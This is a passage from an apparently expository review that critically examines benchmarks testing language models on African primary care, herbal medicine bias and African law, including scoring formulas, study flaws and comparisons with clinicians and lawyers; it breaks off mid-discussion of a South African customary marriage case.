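Olatunji and colleagues also asked people to rate answers to the patient questions without telling them whether a model or a clinician had written each one. Raters with no medical training preferred the models' answers. The researchers asked them to judge whether an answer was relevant, helpful and suited to the African context, but not whether it was correct, so a clear, friendly answer with the wrong dose could have received a high rating.

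These raters gave every model less than 2 out of 5 for reflecting the local context. GPT-4o scored highest, at 1.94, though its answers averaged 4.34 for relevance. Some questions may not need local content, but people evidently found answers helpful even when the answers had little to do with where they lived.

Trained raters have also preferred models to local clinicians. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. Expert raters scored all five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2, above local doctors and nurses on each of 11 measures, including understanding of the local context. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes* (2025), physicians scored agreement with guidelines on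 Kenyan cases out of 5. Five models scored between 4.25 and 4.72, while Kenyan clinicians averaged 2.86.

These results are stronger evidence than the lay ratings, and they count against the idea that models are generally unfit for African primary care. They don't show that models would treat patients better than clinicians would. Rutunda and colleagues reported that raters seemed to favour the models' longer, more structured answers, while the clinicians wrote briefly and lost points for leaving things out. A nurse's two-sentence answer about a fictional patient may omit much of what the nurse would do in practice.

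### Turning a guideline into questions

National guidelines give test writers official answers for a specific country. *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025) introduces Alama Health QA, a test built from Kenya's guidelines. It covers care at dispensaries and health centres, which Kenya calls Levels 2 and 3.

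The researchers first digitised the guidelines, divided them into short passages and indexed these by meaning, so that software could find the ones relevant to a given condition. They gave the passages to Gemini Flash 2.0 Lite, which wrote patient cases, multiple-choice questions and answers with reasons, in English and Swahili. Kenyan physicians helped to write and correct the material. Experts then checked it for clinical accuracy, clarity and cultural fit in a blinded review. This process produced thousands of questions whose reference answers come from Kenyan policy.

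Mutisya and colleagues propose grading more than the final answer. Their "Needle in the Haystack" measure tests whether a model can spot a rare condition among common ones, and "Decision Points" tests whether it reasons correctly at each step of a case. They also assess whether a model adapts its advice to the setting. Their initial results showed significant gaps in performance on local cases. They say this is consistent with models being less accurate on African content than on American tests. If that comparison uses unmatched exams, it has the same weakness as the one that found GPT-4o's nine-point drop.

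A question from a Kenyan guideline does not test knowledge of Kenya if American and Kenyan doctors would treat the patient the same way, because a model could answer it correctly from American text alone. A test writer could compare each reference answer with the American guideline and report separate scores for the questions on which the two differ. Only those questions can show whether a model defaults to Western practice, and they would probably be a minority.

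Multiple-choice questions about guidelines also overstate how well models would advise clinicians, who rarely give a chatbot a list of options that includes the correct answer. *NPCBench* (2026), a test about a cancer of the nose and throat, removed the options from 71 guideline questions. Accuracy fell by 7 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and by 15.5 for GPT-5.1.

Models also often fail to name the guideline they are using. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), no model correctly named the source guideline more than 60 per cent of the time for any country, region or international body. GPT-5 did better than the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 on guidelines from most places, but not on those from mainland China. This suggests that a developer's choice of training data can affect which country's medicine a model handles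 best.

In *IyàwóBench*, models had to decide whether to refer each patient immediately, refer them the same day or treat them at the health centre. Gabriel and colleagues based the reference answers on Nigeria's treatment guidelines and three international ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 67.5 per cent, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 43 per cent. Half of the patients needed immediate referral, so a program that always answered "refer now" would have scored 50 per cent, more than Llama.

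All six models scored 100 per cent for safety, which meant never telling an emergency patient to stay for treatment at the health centre. But two almost never answered in the required format, and the scoring counted their unreadable answers as safe. A program that always answered "refer now" would also get a perfect safety score, even though it would send every mild case of malaria to hospital. One author set all the reference answers without independent review, and he owns a medical product that uses Claude Sonnet.

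Even real agreement with a guideline doesn't make advice safe. In *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support*, Wanyama, Kiptinness and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used a model in 2024. The model's advice agreed with local guidelines in 1,455 of them, or 99 per cent. Yet 7.8 per cent of the records contained actively harmful recommendations, according to Gabriel and colleagues' summary of the study. Only 14 records departed from the guidelines, so most of the records with harmful recommendations must have agreed with them.

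### Details that should change nothing

A model can also go wrong by paying too much attention to where a patient comes from. Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri (2026), in *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs*, tested this with 150 MedQA questions. They added the patient's identity (such as "Muslim man"), a detail about the setting (such as symptoms that began during prayers at a mosque), or both. A clinician confirmed that none of the additions changed the correct answer. As a control, they added a neutral sentence saying that the patient arrived with a relative and showed identification.

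They did this for Indigenous Canadian, Middle Eastern Muslim and Southeast Asian patients. The table shows accuracy when models gave only the letter of their answer, with the scores for both cues averaged over the three groups:

| Model | Original question | Neutral sentence | Identity and setting | Loss compared with neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 90.7% | 86.4% | 4.2 points |
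| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.7% | 94.0% | 86.9% | 7.1 points |
| MedGemma 27B | 72.0% | 72.7% | 68.9% | 3.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.7% | 60.7% | 58.0% | 2.7 points |
| MedGemma 4B | 54.0% | 52.7% | 50.0% | 2.7 points |

All five models did worse with both cues. When they had to explain their answers briefly, they still lost accuracy compared with the original questions, though MedGemma 27B lost only 0.6 points. In that format, GPT-5.2 gave wrong answers to 4 to 7 per cent of the questions it had originally got right, depending on the group.

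Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri conclude that identity phrases hurt performance more than details about the setting do. The accuracy scores don't clearly support this. When the models answered with only a letter, an identity phrase alone lowered accuracy by less than 1 point for four of the five models, compared with the neutral sentence. Most of the loss appeared only when the researchers added both an identity phrase and a setting detail. That version had two additions while the control had one, so some of the loss may come from the extra distraction.

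The control results are also odd. When models explained their answers, the neutral sentence changed no answers from four of the five, including Llama 3.1 8B. The same sentence had lowered Llama's score by 4 points when the model gave only a letter.

In several explanations, a model assumed without evidence that a disease was more common in the patient's group, or blamed a diet that the question never mentioned. It then gave too little weight to the symptoms that should have decided the answer. None of the three groups is African, so the experiment shows a kind of error to look for in questions about African patients, but not how often it happens.

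A model that ignores a patient's background could get a perfect result in this experiment and still wrongly give the baby in Kisumu the American vaccines. A test of African medicine needs some cases in which the patient's location changes the correct answer and others in which it doesn't. Bui and colleagues found no medical benchmark that separates these two kinds of case.

Medical professionals disagree about whether a model should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt it to the culture. In a survey by Bui and colleagues, 65 per cent of those in Germany wanted the same answer, compared with 43 per cent in the United States. The survey made respondents choose one rule for all of medicine, although some answers, such as vaccine schedules, depend on the country and others, such as how a drug works, do not. It also included no African countries.

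## Testing how models treat African herbal medicine

Unlike the exam questions that Olatunji and colleagues collected, questions about herbal remedies often have no agreed answers, because people disagree about whether a model should recommend the remedies at all. In *Africa Health Check*, Nimo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether medical models favour Western drugs over African herbs that supposedly work equally well.

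The researchers searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for English-language studies published from 2020 to 2024. From these they compiled more than 130 country-remedy pairs, covering over 100 remedies in ten countries. One pairs Uganda with bitter leaf, a shrub used for fever and malaria, and another pairs Zambia with aloe vera, used for wounds. They tested five models from 2024, BioMistral 7B and two sizes each of OpenBioLLM and UltraMedical, all far weaker than the leading chatbots of late 2026.

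Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri describe this as a study of one cultural group, although its entries range from Morocco to South Africa. But Nimo and colleagues do treat each country as a single culture, and they acknowledge that their test can't show whether a model knows how Yoruba and Hausa herbal medicine differ within Nigeria.

### Three versions of one question

GPT-4o turned the entries into multiple-choice questions, which the first author checked. Each has four options: a herb that people use for the condition, an unrelated herb, a suitable drug and an unsuitable drug. In one example, a 25-year-old man from Cameroon has malaria. The reference answer is the herb *Spilanthes oleracea*. The other options are dwarf palm, chloroquine (a malaria drug) and metformin (a diabetes drug).

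In the full-context version, the model gets a description of the patient and must choose the most appropriate "traditional medicinal herbal plant". In the no-context version, it gets only the four options and an instruction to choose the best one. The misleading version adds irrelevant or false notes to the options, such as the claim that Europeans used chloroquine for centuries in folk medicine. WHO (2019), the UN's health agency, dates the drug's introduction to 1934.

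The table shows how often each model chose a herb, as a percentage. The last column gives the share of those choices that were correct when the model had the full context.

| Model | Any herb, no context | Any herb, full context | Right herb, no context | Right herb, full context | Share of chosen herbs that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 52 | 98 | 26 | 50 | 50 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 54 | 85 | 27 | 48 | 56 |
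| OpenBioLLM 70B | 79 | 86 | 39 | 49 | 57 |
| UltraMedical 8B | 56 | 85 | 27 | 48 | 56 |
| UltraMedical 70B | 49 | 90 | 25 | 52 | 58 |

Models scored 10 to 28 points higher with context, and Nimo and colleagues conclude that context helps models identify the right remedy. But the full-context question asks for a herbal plant, so a model that follows the instruction can rule out both drugs. Guessing between the two herbs would then score 50 per cent, about what the models got, so they showed little knowledge of which herb people use for which condition.

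Four of the five models also chose the wrong herb more often, by 8 to 23 points. Nimo and colleagues recognise this as a limitation. In the Cameroonian example, the wrong herb is dwarf palm, which their dataset lists as a Moroccan remedy for digestive disorders. Choosing it for a man with malaria in Cameroon is close to a Pan-African generalisation.

The misleading version has a similar problem. With it, OpenBioLLM 70B chose the right herb 10 percentage points more often than with the full context, which Nimo and colleagues attribute to superficial cultural cues. But this version also includes a warning that the notes may be misleading and an instruction to choose "the aligned traditional remedy". The share of answers naming any herb rose from 86 to 98 per cent, which by itself would explain about two-thirds of the improvement.

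The no-context version contains no question, so none of its options is correct. It is meant to show a model's default preference, and OpenBioLLM 70B chose herbs 79 per cent of the time, the opposite of a Western default. UltraMedical 70B chose the suitable drug 44 per cent of the time and the unsuitable one 7 per cent, although with no patient described there is no reason to prefer chloroquine to metformin. The other options may have hinted at the disease, or the suitable drugs may be better known.

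At least one row of the results is also suspect. OpenBioLLM 8B and UltraMedical 8B have the same four full-context percentages to the last decimal place, though their results differ in the other two versions. The match is more likely to be a copying mistake than a coincidence.

### The Cultural Bias Score

In a second test, Nimo and colleagues had the three smaller models complete a sentence about a patient and compared the probabilities of a herb and a drug as the next words. They summarised the results with a version of the *Cultural Bias Score* from an earlier study of Arabic. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) used the score to measure how often models preferred Western names, foods and drinks in sentences where only Arab ones made sense. Most models in that study scored between 40 and 60 per cent, while a good model would have scored close to 0.

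In the medical version, the score is the share of prompts on which the model finds the drug at least as probable as the herb:

Cultural Bias Score = prompts where log P(drug) ≥ log P(herb) / all prompts

A log-probability is the logarithm of a probability. It is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a more probable word. Because a name can consist of several tokens, the score uses the average over its tokens. These four pairs have invented values:

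| Patient | Herb | Drug | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever in Uganda | Bitter leaf, −3.1 | Malaria tablets, −2.2 | 1 |
| Sores in South Africa | Natal primrose, −5.0 | Antiseptic cream, −2.6 | 1 |
| Wound in Zambia | Aloe vera, −1.9 | Antibiotic ointment, −2.4 | 0 |
| Cough in Ghana | Hoary basil, −4.2 | Cough syrup, −4.2 | 1 |

The score is 3/4, or 0.75. The cough is a tie, and ties count towards the drug. The sores count the same as the fever, although the difference between the two treatments is much larger for the sores.

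Outsiders can't calculate this score for many commercial models because those models' probabilities aren't public. *AfriNORM* (Gali, Belay and colleagues, 2026) therefore adapts the score to count a model's final choices instead.

### Tracing the preference to the prompt

The Cultural Bias Score doesn't show whether words such as "in Uganda" influenced the model. To find out, Nimo and colleagues devised *Cultural Bias Attribution*, which uses an existing method called integrated gradients. It works as follows:

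1. Take the full prompt and make a second version without any cultural information.
2. Convert both into the lists of numbers that the model uses to represent words, and create a series of intermediate versions between them.
3. For each version, calculate how much a tiny change in each word's numbers would change the log-probability of the drug. This rate of change is the *gradient*.
4. Average each word's gradients and multiply by the difference between its numbers in the two prompts. The result is that word's contribution.
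5. Add up the contributions of all the words, then repeat the calculation for the herb.

A prompt scores 1 if the drug's total is at least as high as the herb's, and 0 otherwise. The final score is the average over all prompts.

The contributions add up to approximately the change in log-probability between the stripped prompt and the full one. Suppose adding "in Uganda" raises the log-probability of bitter leaf from −4.0 to −3.1 and that of the malaria tablets from −2.4 to −2.2. The increase is 0.9 for bitter leaf and only 0.2 for the tablets, so this prompt counts as 0 for attribution. It still counts as 1 for the Cultural Bias Score because the tablets remain more probable.

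With no examples or special instructions in the prompt (*zero-shot*), BioMistral had a Cultural Bias Score of about 0.73, and the other two models scored about 0.80. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt lowered the scores by roughly 0.05 to 0.20.

Telling the models what role to play had mixed effects. BioMistral's score fell to about 0.63, and OpenBioLLM 8B scored moderately. But the instruction strengthened UltraMedical 8B's preference for drugs, giving it very high scores on both measures. A developer would have to test such an instruction on each model separately.

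The attribution scores are harder to interpret. Nimo and colleagues read a high attribution score and a moderate Cultural Bias Score as a sign that the prompt is steering a model towards local remedies. But under their formula, a high attribution score means that the cultural words usually favoured the drug over the herb. They also warn that integrated gradients can credit the wrong words, because models don't respond proportionally to changes.

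### Common words and rare plants

A model with no preference would have a Cultural Bias Score of 0.5. Nimo and colleagues call a score near 0.6 "more balanced", but a model that scores 0.6 still favours the drug in three prompts out of five. The zero-shot scores are well above 0.5. With about 130 prompts, a score of 0.73 has a margin of error of around 0.08.

A high score still doesn't prove that a model prefers the drug as a treatment. Drug names probably appear far more often in training text than the names of African plants, and a language model gives common words a higher probability in most sentences. Naous and colleagues calculated their version of the score for simple programs that only count sequences of up to four words in a text collection. Even with word counts alone, the scores varied with the text collection, and the program built from Arabic Wikipedia had the most Western score.

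Other features of words matter too. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* reports that models had trouble recognising some very common Arab place names because the same words had other meanings in Arabic. "Bitter leaf" could similarly be read as a plain description of a leaf. Long plant names may push the score in the opposite direction, because once a model has produced the first few pieces of a name it has learned, the remaining pieces can be almost certain, which raises the average.

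*Surface Form Competition* (2021) offers a correction for common words. It divides an answer's probability after the full prompt by its probability after a short, neutral phrase such as "The treatment is":

corrected score = P(answer | full prompt) / P(answer | neutral phrase)

Suppose the malaria tablets have a probability of 0.02 after the full prompt and 0.01 after the neutral phrase, while bitter leaf has 0.004 and 0.0005. After the full prompt, the tablets are five times as probable as bitter leaf. But the description of the patient makes the tablets only twice as probable as they were after the neutral phrase, and bitter leaf eight times as probable, so the corrected score favours bitter leaf. Nimo and colleagues did not make this correction, and it could change their result considerably.

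The two parts of their study also gave conflicting results. UltraMedical 8B favoured the drug in about 80 per cent of the sentences it completed, yet it chose a herb 56 per cent of the time in the no-context questions. At least one of these figures must reflect the test's format more than any stable preference.

### A test that checks knowledge first

A test of bias against herbal medicine needs to distinguish between a model that rejects a herb and one that never learned about it. *TreeProbe* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for Tibetan medicine. Each of its 3,289 multiple-choice questions has one answer that is correct in Tibetan medicine and three distractors: a mistake within Tibetan medicine, an answer from Chinese medicine and an answer from biomedicine. Licensed doctors of Chinese medicine and biomedicine supplied the last two after reading a neutral description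 of the case.

The best of six models, Qwen3.5, averaged 61 per cent in the zero-shot test. For each model, Zhang and colleagues then selected treatment questions that it had answered correctly and for which experts agreed that all three traditions had comparable treatments. The new prompt clearly concerned Tibetan medicine and offered a correct answer from each tradition. Four models kept the Tibetan answer 72 to 85 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 58 per cent and DeepSeek-V3.2 50 per cent. Since the models had already identified the Tibetan answers, their switches to another tradition are better evidence of a preference than a low score would be.

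The study's main measure of drift is weaker. It compares how many wrong answers came from the two outside traditions with how many were Tibetan mistakes:

drift = ln((Chinese + biomedical + 0.5) / (Tibetan mistakes + 0.5))

Zhang and colleagues treat any value above 0 as drift towards outside medicine. But two of the three wrong options come from outside, so a model that picked wrong answers at random would score about ln 2, or 0.69. The models' values ranged from about 0.48 to 0.91, with Claude's the highest. This means roughly 62 to 71 per cent of their errors were outside answers, compared with 67 per cent by chance.

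### Bias or sound advice?

Calling a model biased for recommending drugs over herbs assumes that the herbs work as well. If a drug cures more patients, a medical model should recommend the drug.

Nimo and colleagues argue that an answer naming only the drug is correct but may be of little practical use. They cite estimates that 80 per cent of Africans rely on herbal medicine for primary care, and note that the WHO has long encouraged countries to integrate traditional medicine into their health systems. *Plants with antimalarial properties* (Aracil and Green, 2019) adds that malaria drugs can be hard to get in remote areas and of poor quality. Some governments and charities promote herbal malaria treatments with a standard preparation and dose, according to *Improved Traditional Phytomedicines in Current Use for the Clinical Treatment of Malaria* (Willcox, 2011).

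The 80 per cent figure is a poor guide to how people treat any one disease. Aracil and Green cite an analysis in which 20 per cent of respondents used herbs for malaria, ranging from none to 75 per cent depending on the place.

WHO supports traditional medicine in general, but not every remedy. For malaria, WHO's *Global Malaria Programme* recommends confirming the diagnosis with a test and giving effective treatment within 24 hours of the start of fever. The standard treatment combines a derivative of artemisinin, a substance from the plant *Artemisia annua*, with a second drug. But in *The use of non-pharmaceutical forms of Artemisia* (2019), WHO opposes using the plant itself in any form to prevent or treat malaria. The evidence review behind this position lists problems with dosage, quality control and proof that such remedies are safe and effective.

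Nimo and colleagues say that, to make the comparison fair, they kept a herb only if published research showed that it was about as safe and effective as an established drug. But their checklist doesn't ensure this. It requires a recent English-language study of an African plant that describes the preparation and dose and meets a minimum standard of evidence. Safety data and a control group are optional, and no item requires a comparison with a drug. Nimo and colleagues accept that the herb and the drug may not always be equivalent.

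Nimo and colleagues use bitter leaf to illustrate a culturally adapted answer about malaria in Nigeria, but the clinical evidence for it is weak. Aracil and Green found one trial, from 2009, in which 33 Ugandan patients drank an infusion of the leaves, with no control group. *Ethnomedicinal plants used for malaria treatment in Rukungiri District, Western Uganda* reports that two weeks later, 67 per cent had an "adequate clinical response". *Do ethnobotanical and laboratory data predict clinical safety and efficacy* explains that a patient without a fever can meet this standard while still carrying parasites. The parasites cleared completely in 32 per cent of those who responded, then returned in 71 per cent of that group. These percentages match 22, 7 and 5 patients, which would leave only two of the 33 free of parasites.

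The drug combination artemether-lumefantrine does far better than bitter leaf. IDDO (2023), a research organisation that pools data on infectious diseases, reports on a study of 579 patients who took it. After 28 days, the treatment had succeeded in an estimated 95.4 per cent, or 99.8 per cent after the usual adjustment for new infections. The two studies had different patients and designs, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap in results. A model that recommends artemether-lumefantrine over bitter leaf is therefore giving sound advice.

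Chloroquine, the drug in the Cameroonian question, is a worse choice. Aracil and Green list artemisinin combinations as the first-line treatment for the deadliest form of malaria, partly because resistance has made chloroquine unreliable. So the question's "Western" option is outdated, and a model could have good reason to avoid it.

Some herbs have better evidence than bitter leaf. In a randomised trial in Mali, 89 per cent of patients who took a preparation of Mexican prickly poppy needed no second treatment within 28 days, compared with 95 per cent of those on an artemisinin combination. But traditional healers had diagnosed the patients by their symptoms, so some may not have had malaria. Aracil and Green found only nine clinical trials of plants for malaria between 2005 and early 2018. In *A review of efficacy and safety of Ugandan anti-malarial plants*, Angupale, Tusiimire and Ngwuluka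 (2023) see bitter leaf as a possible ingredient in future treatments, especially as parasites in East Africa begin to resist artemisinin combinations. They identify relapse as its main weakness.

A test writer can avoid much of this dispute by asking about custom and treatment separately. "Which plant do many Ugandans use for fever?" is about custom, and bitter leaf is a correct answer. "What should an adult in Kampala with confirmed malaria take?" is a medical question, and its reference answer should come from Uganda's treatment guidelines. Another question could describe someone who has drunk bitter-leaf tea for two days and still has a fever. A good answer would identify the tea as a common fever remedy, advise a malaria test that day and recommend the standard drugs if the test is positive. Each type of question needs its own score because a model could answer the medical question correctly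 and still get the one about bitter leaf wrong.

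## Testing knowledge of African law

Courts in many African countries enforce a community's customary law, which often covers marriage, land and inheritance, alongside statutes and earlier judgments. A model therefore has to identify which body of law applies to a person before it can answer a question about that person's rights.

### Several bodies of law in one country

A constitution usually overrides a country's other laws, including statutes, which a parliament passes, and case law, the rules that courts set out when they decide disputes. Colonial powers left behind whole legal systems, which African governments have since changed in different ways. The last column of this table lists errors to test for.

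| Body of law | Example | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| English common law | Nigerian courts can still apply some English statutes that were in force on 1 January 1900 | Giving England's current rule |
| Roman-Dutch law | In South Africa, a dog's owner can be liable for a bite without having been careless | Requiring negligence |
| French civil law | Senegal has its own codes, built on the French model | Citing the French code |
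| OHADA business law | The same company law applies in Senegal, Cameroon and 15 other states | Citing French company law |
| Islamic law | Kenya's Kadhis' courts can decide inheritance disputes between Muslims | Applying Kenya's general inheritance statute |
| Customary law | Tsonga custom in South Africa has its own rules on second marriages | Describing "African tradition" |

OHADA is the Organisation for the Harmonisation of Business Law in Africa. Its uniform acts apply directly in its member states, most of them French-speaking, and override conflicting national law.

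More than one body of law can apply to the same person. If a Muslim shopkeeper in Dakar dies, OHADA law governs her company, while the Muslim inheritance rules in Senegal's Family Code may govern her estate. A model could give accurate answers about each and still apply the wrong one to her case.

Customary law is harder still, because the version that colonial officials, scholars and judges recorded can differ a lot from the living law that a community follows now. In *Bhe v Magistrate, Khayelitsha* (2004), South Africa's Constitutional Court struck down the recorded rule that put male relatives first in inheritance. In *Shilubana v Nwamitwa* (2008), it accepted that the Valoyi, a community in Limpopo, could change their own custom so that a woman could become chief. A language model mostly learns the recorded version, which the community may have abandoned.

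### What direct tests have found

There is little direct evidence of what models know about African law. No published test appears to measure their stored knowledge of Kenyan, Nigerian or Ghanaian law, OHADA law, or any people's customary law. The closest is a small test of South African private law.

On 1 March 2025, Thaldar gave three fictional disputes, each naming a South African place, to ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 Beta (*Can AI Think Like a Lawyer?*, 2025). The models had 300 words to explain whether one person had a claim against the other and cite relevant cases. Thaldar assessed the answers on seven criteria, including whether they identified the right claim, described its requirements, cited real and relevant cases, and considered possible defences.

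In the first dispute, a dachshund bites a visitor without provocation. Roman-Dutch law gives the visitor a claim called *actio de pauperie*, which makes an owner liable when a domestic animal acts against the nature of its kind. All five models identified the claim. DeepSeek then wrongly treated the owner's negligence as relevant and cited an unrelated case from 1864, *Mackintosh v Mackintosh*. The citation looks like one from the Scottish law reports, so the case may be real but from the wrong country. Claude cited a relevant South African case but misdescribed it, and Grok gave the same case the wrong year.

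In the second, harder dispute, a garage stores a customer's car after he refuses to take it back, then asks him to pay for the storage. The right claim is *negotiorum gestio*, which covers someone who looks after another person's affairs without being asked. Only Claude identified it without adding other claims. ChatGPT and DeepSeek identified it but also mentioned unjustified enrichment, while Gemini and Grok missed it and suggested unjustified enrichment or an implied contract.

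English law has no general claim of this kind, so an English lawyer might well argue that there was an implied contract. The suggestion therefore looks like a Western default, but it isn't entirely wrong. Thaldar points out that an implied contract is plausible if the customer knew about the storage and didn't object.

The third dispute concerned financial loss caused by negligence. Across all three disputes, Thaldar ranked Claude first and ChatGPT a close second because it invented cases. Most models ignored statutes unless prompted to use them.

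One assessor graded only 15 answers, so the ranking could easily change with different disputes. The test also mixes stored knowledge with web search, since Grok could search the internet while ChatGPT and Claude, according to Thaldar, relied on their training. It included no matching disputes under English or American law, so it can't show whether the models do worse on South African law.

*Humans v machine* (Baboolal-Frank, Papadopoulos and Schoeman, 2025) reports a second South African experiment, which compared people with ChatGPT 4.0 in a moot court in April 2024. A moot court tests argument as well as recall, so it is a poor measure of stored knowledge.

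*Multi-Hall-SA* (Ralethe and Buys, 2026) tested whether four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters could spot errors in statements about South African government services, such as claiming unemployment insurance. The statements were true ones from the government's services website, with errors planted in half of them. The models' F1 score, which combines the share of errors they caught with the share of flagged statements that did contain errors, was about 9 points lower in isiXhosa than in English and 16 points lower in Sepedi, with isiZulu and Sesotho in between. Supplying the models with relevant facts, using close to perfect retrieval, narrowed these gaps by an average of 59 per cent.

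The statements were the same in every language, so the gaps come from the language used and don't measure how much South African law the models knew. Some of the statements altered to be false may still be true. One replaces Pretoria with Durban as the location of social security offices that process grant applications, but the agency has offices in both cities.

### The same problem in three cities

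A test of Kenyan statutes and a test of English statutes can't be compared directly, because the two countries' statutes cover different subjects in different amounts of detail. Comparative lawyers avoid this by starting from a practical problem and asking how each country solves it, an approach called *functionalism*. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to language models.

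Researchers took 100 problems from an American legal advice forum on Reddit, split evenly between housing, employment, family, and crime and traffic. They removed details that identified the place, such as the names of courts. In one of the edited problems, a tenant's lease ended 45 days ago, the landlord still has the deposit, and the question is how long the landlord can keep it.

The researchers asked three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to answer each question for Los Angeles, London and Sydney, cite the exact provision and summarise it. They ran each question ten times and kept the most frequent response. Two qualified lawyers then looked up the provision and compared it with the model's summary. A citation one subsection out counted as a minor hallucination, while a summary unrelated to the law counted as a major one.

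The first two columns of results are the published rates, and the last is calculated from the published counts.

| City | Any hallucination | Major hallucination | Any hallucination, if the model cited a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 50% |
| London | 55% | 37% | 61% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 68% |

Each published rate has a margin of error of about 6 points, so Los Angeles clearly did better than Sydney, but the difference between London and Sydney in the first column could be luck.

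The last column matters because models could also answer that no written law applied. Gemini did so in a quarter of cases, and the published error rates include these answers in the total without counting them as errors. Gemini's error rate of 53 per cent therefore looks slightly better than Claude's 56. Among answers that cited a law, Gemini was wrong 71 per cent of the time and Claude 56 per cent. Some of Gemini's "no law" answers may have been right, but a test of African law should check them, because otherwise a model could improve its score by wrongly saying that no law applies.

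Curran and colleagues suspect that the amount of online text explains the differences, since California has about 39 million people and New South Wales 8 million. Their Australian results fit this explanation. Models hallucinated 39 per cent of the time when they cited the Fair Work Act, which covers all of Australia, but were wrong in all 32 cases when they cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales. If the amount of text is the reason, laws of individual Nigerian states could be much harder for models than federal ones.

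The test included no African city, so its rates can't be used as estimates for Nairobi or Abidjan. The method needs two changes to work there. Local lawyers should add their own problems, because those from American Reddit users won't include cases such as a chief reallocating a widow's field. The method also needs another way of checking answers, because the lawyers in the test checked almost everything against written codes and statutes, which isn't possible for unwritten custom.

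Across ten runs of each question, the more often a model repeated a response, the less likely that response was to be a hallucination, with a rank correlation of −0.89. The correlation uses error rates for groups of answers, so it overstates how well repetition predicts whether any single answer is right.

Models' knowledge can also vary within one legal system. American research from 2024, which Curran and colleagues cite, found differences between federal circuits, and found that models recalled the Supreme Court's decisions best and trial courts' decisions worst. Those models are now old, but an African test should still score each level of court separately.

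### A national test from Colombia

The best recent template for a large test of one country's law comes from Colombia. For *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) collected 1,084 questions from law students and the project's legal team. A legal assistant checked each question, a specialist reviewed it, and the two decided together whether to accept it. They kept 1,042 questions across ten areas of law and edited 93 per cent of them at least once. Most areas had only one specialist, so nobody independently checked that person's judgement.

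The test has 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each, 682 short-answer questions and 55 questions that need a longer legal analysis. Fifteen models answered in Spanish without web access.

| Model | Multiple choice | Written answers, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 0.447 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.9% | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.9% | 0.451 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 72.8% | 0.359 |
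| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.2% | 0.352 |
| Command R | 57.7% | 0.329 |

A written score of 0.45 doesn't mean that 45 per cent of the answers were correct. Two model judges compared the facts in each answer with those in a reference answer, using

score = 0.75 × F1 + 0.25 × similarity of meaning

F1 = shared facts / (shared facts + ½ × (extra facts + missing facts))

If the reference contains four facts and an answer gives three of them plus three true facts that are not in the reference, its F1 is 3 / (3 + ½ × (3 + 1)), or 0.6, although everything in the answer is correct. In a sample of 323 judgements, a Colombian legal team rated 41.8 per cent of answers useful to a practising lawyer, while a separate model judge rated only 8.8 per cent useful. The ranking of the models was still similar under each scoring method, and multiple-choice scores predicted that ranking well.

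The separate judge also checked 5,140 citations of laws. It found that 53.2 per cent were correct, 45.2 per cent cited a real law that didn't support the claim, and 1.6 per cent cited a law that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 did best, with 90.3 per cent correct, but it was also the judge. Manrique and colleagues show that it gave its own answers harsher overall marks than the legal team did. Its citation score could still be too high, because a model that gets an article wrong when writing could get it wrong again when grading. In the sample that people checked, every citation error the judge reported was real, and its only mistakes were errors it missed. The true share of correct citations may therefore be below 53 per cent.

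Models tended to make the same mistakes. When several got a multiple-choice question wrong, an average of 87 per cent of them picked the same wrong option. Taking the majority answer of all 15 scored 84.3 per cent, below Gemini alone. Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, and infer that the models collectively know the answers. But 15 blind guessers would do just as well:

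1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 0.987

The hardest written questions asked for exact facts, such as which judge wrote a ruling or which article of a 2022 law sets the requirements for conciliators. These Colombian results suggest that questions about statutes can be very hard when the answer is an exact article or a fraction such as Ghana's three-sixteenths. Thaldar had chosen uncodified law partly because statutes seemed easier.

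Some of the hardest multiple-choice questions were unfair. Two referred to a resolution that the models hadn't received, one depended on a very recent ruling, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". African test writers could catch such faults by reviewing every question that nearly all models miss.

None of these scores is an estimate for an African country. They also don't show that models know less about Colombia than about the United States, because the test had no American questions for comparison.

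### Must a first wife consent to a second marriage?

Testing knowledge of customary law takes more care than testing knowledge of a statute. One example is whether South African customary law requires a first wife's consent before her husband marries a second wife.

The Recognition of Customary Marriages Act 1998 allows a man to have more than one customary wife, but it doesn't mention the first wife's consent. The main authority is the Constitutional Court's judgment in *Mayelane v Ngwenyama* (2013). Modjadji Mayelane had married Hlengani Moyana under Tsonga custom in 1984. After he died, Mphephu Ngwenyama claimed that she had married him in 2008. Mayelane argued that the second marriage was invalid because she had not consented to it.

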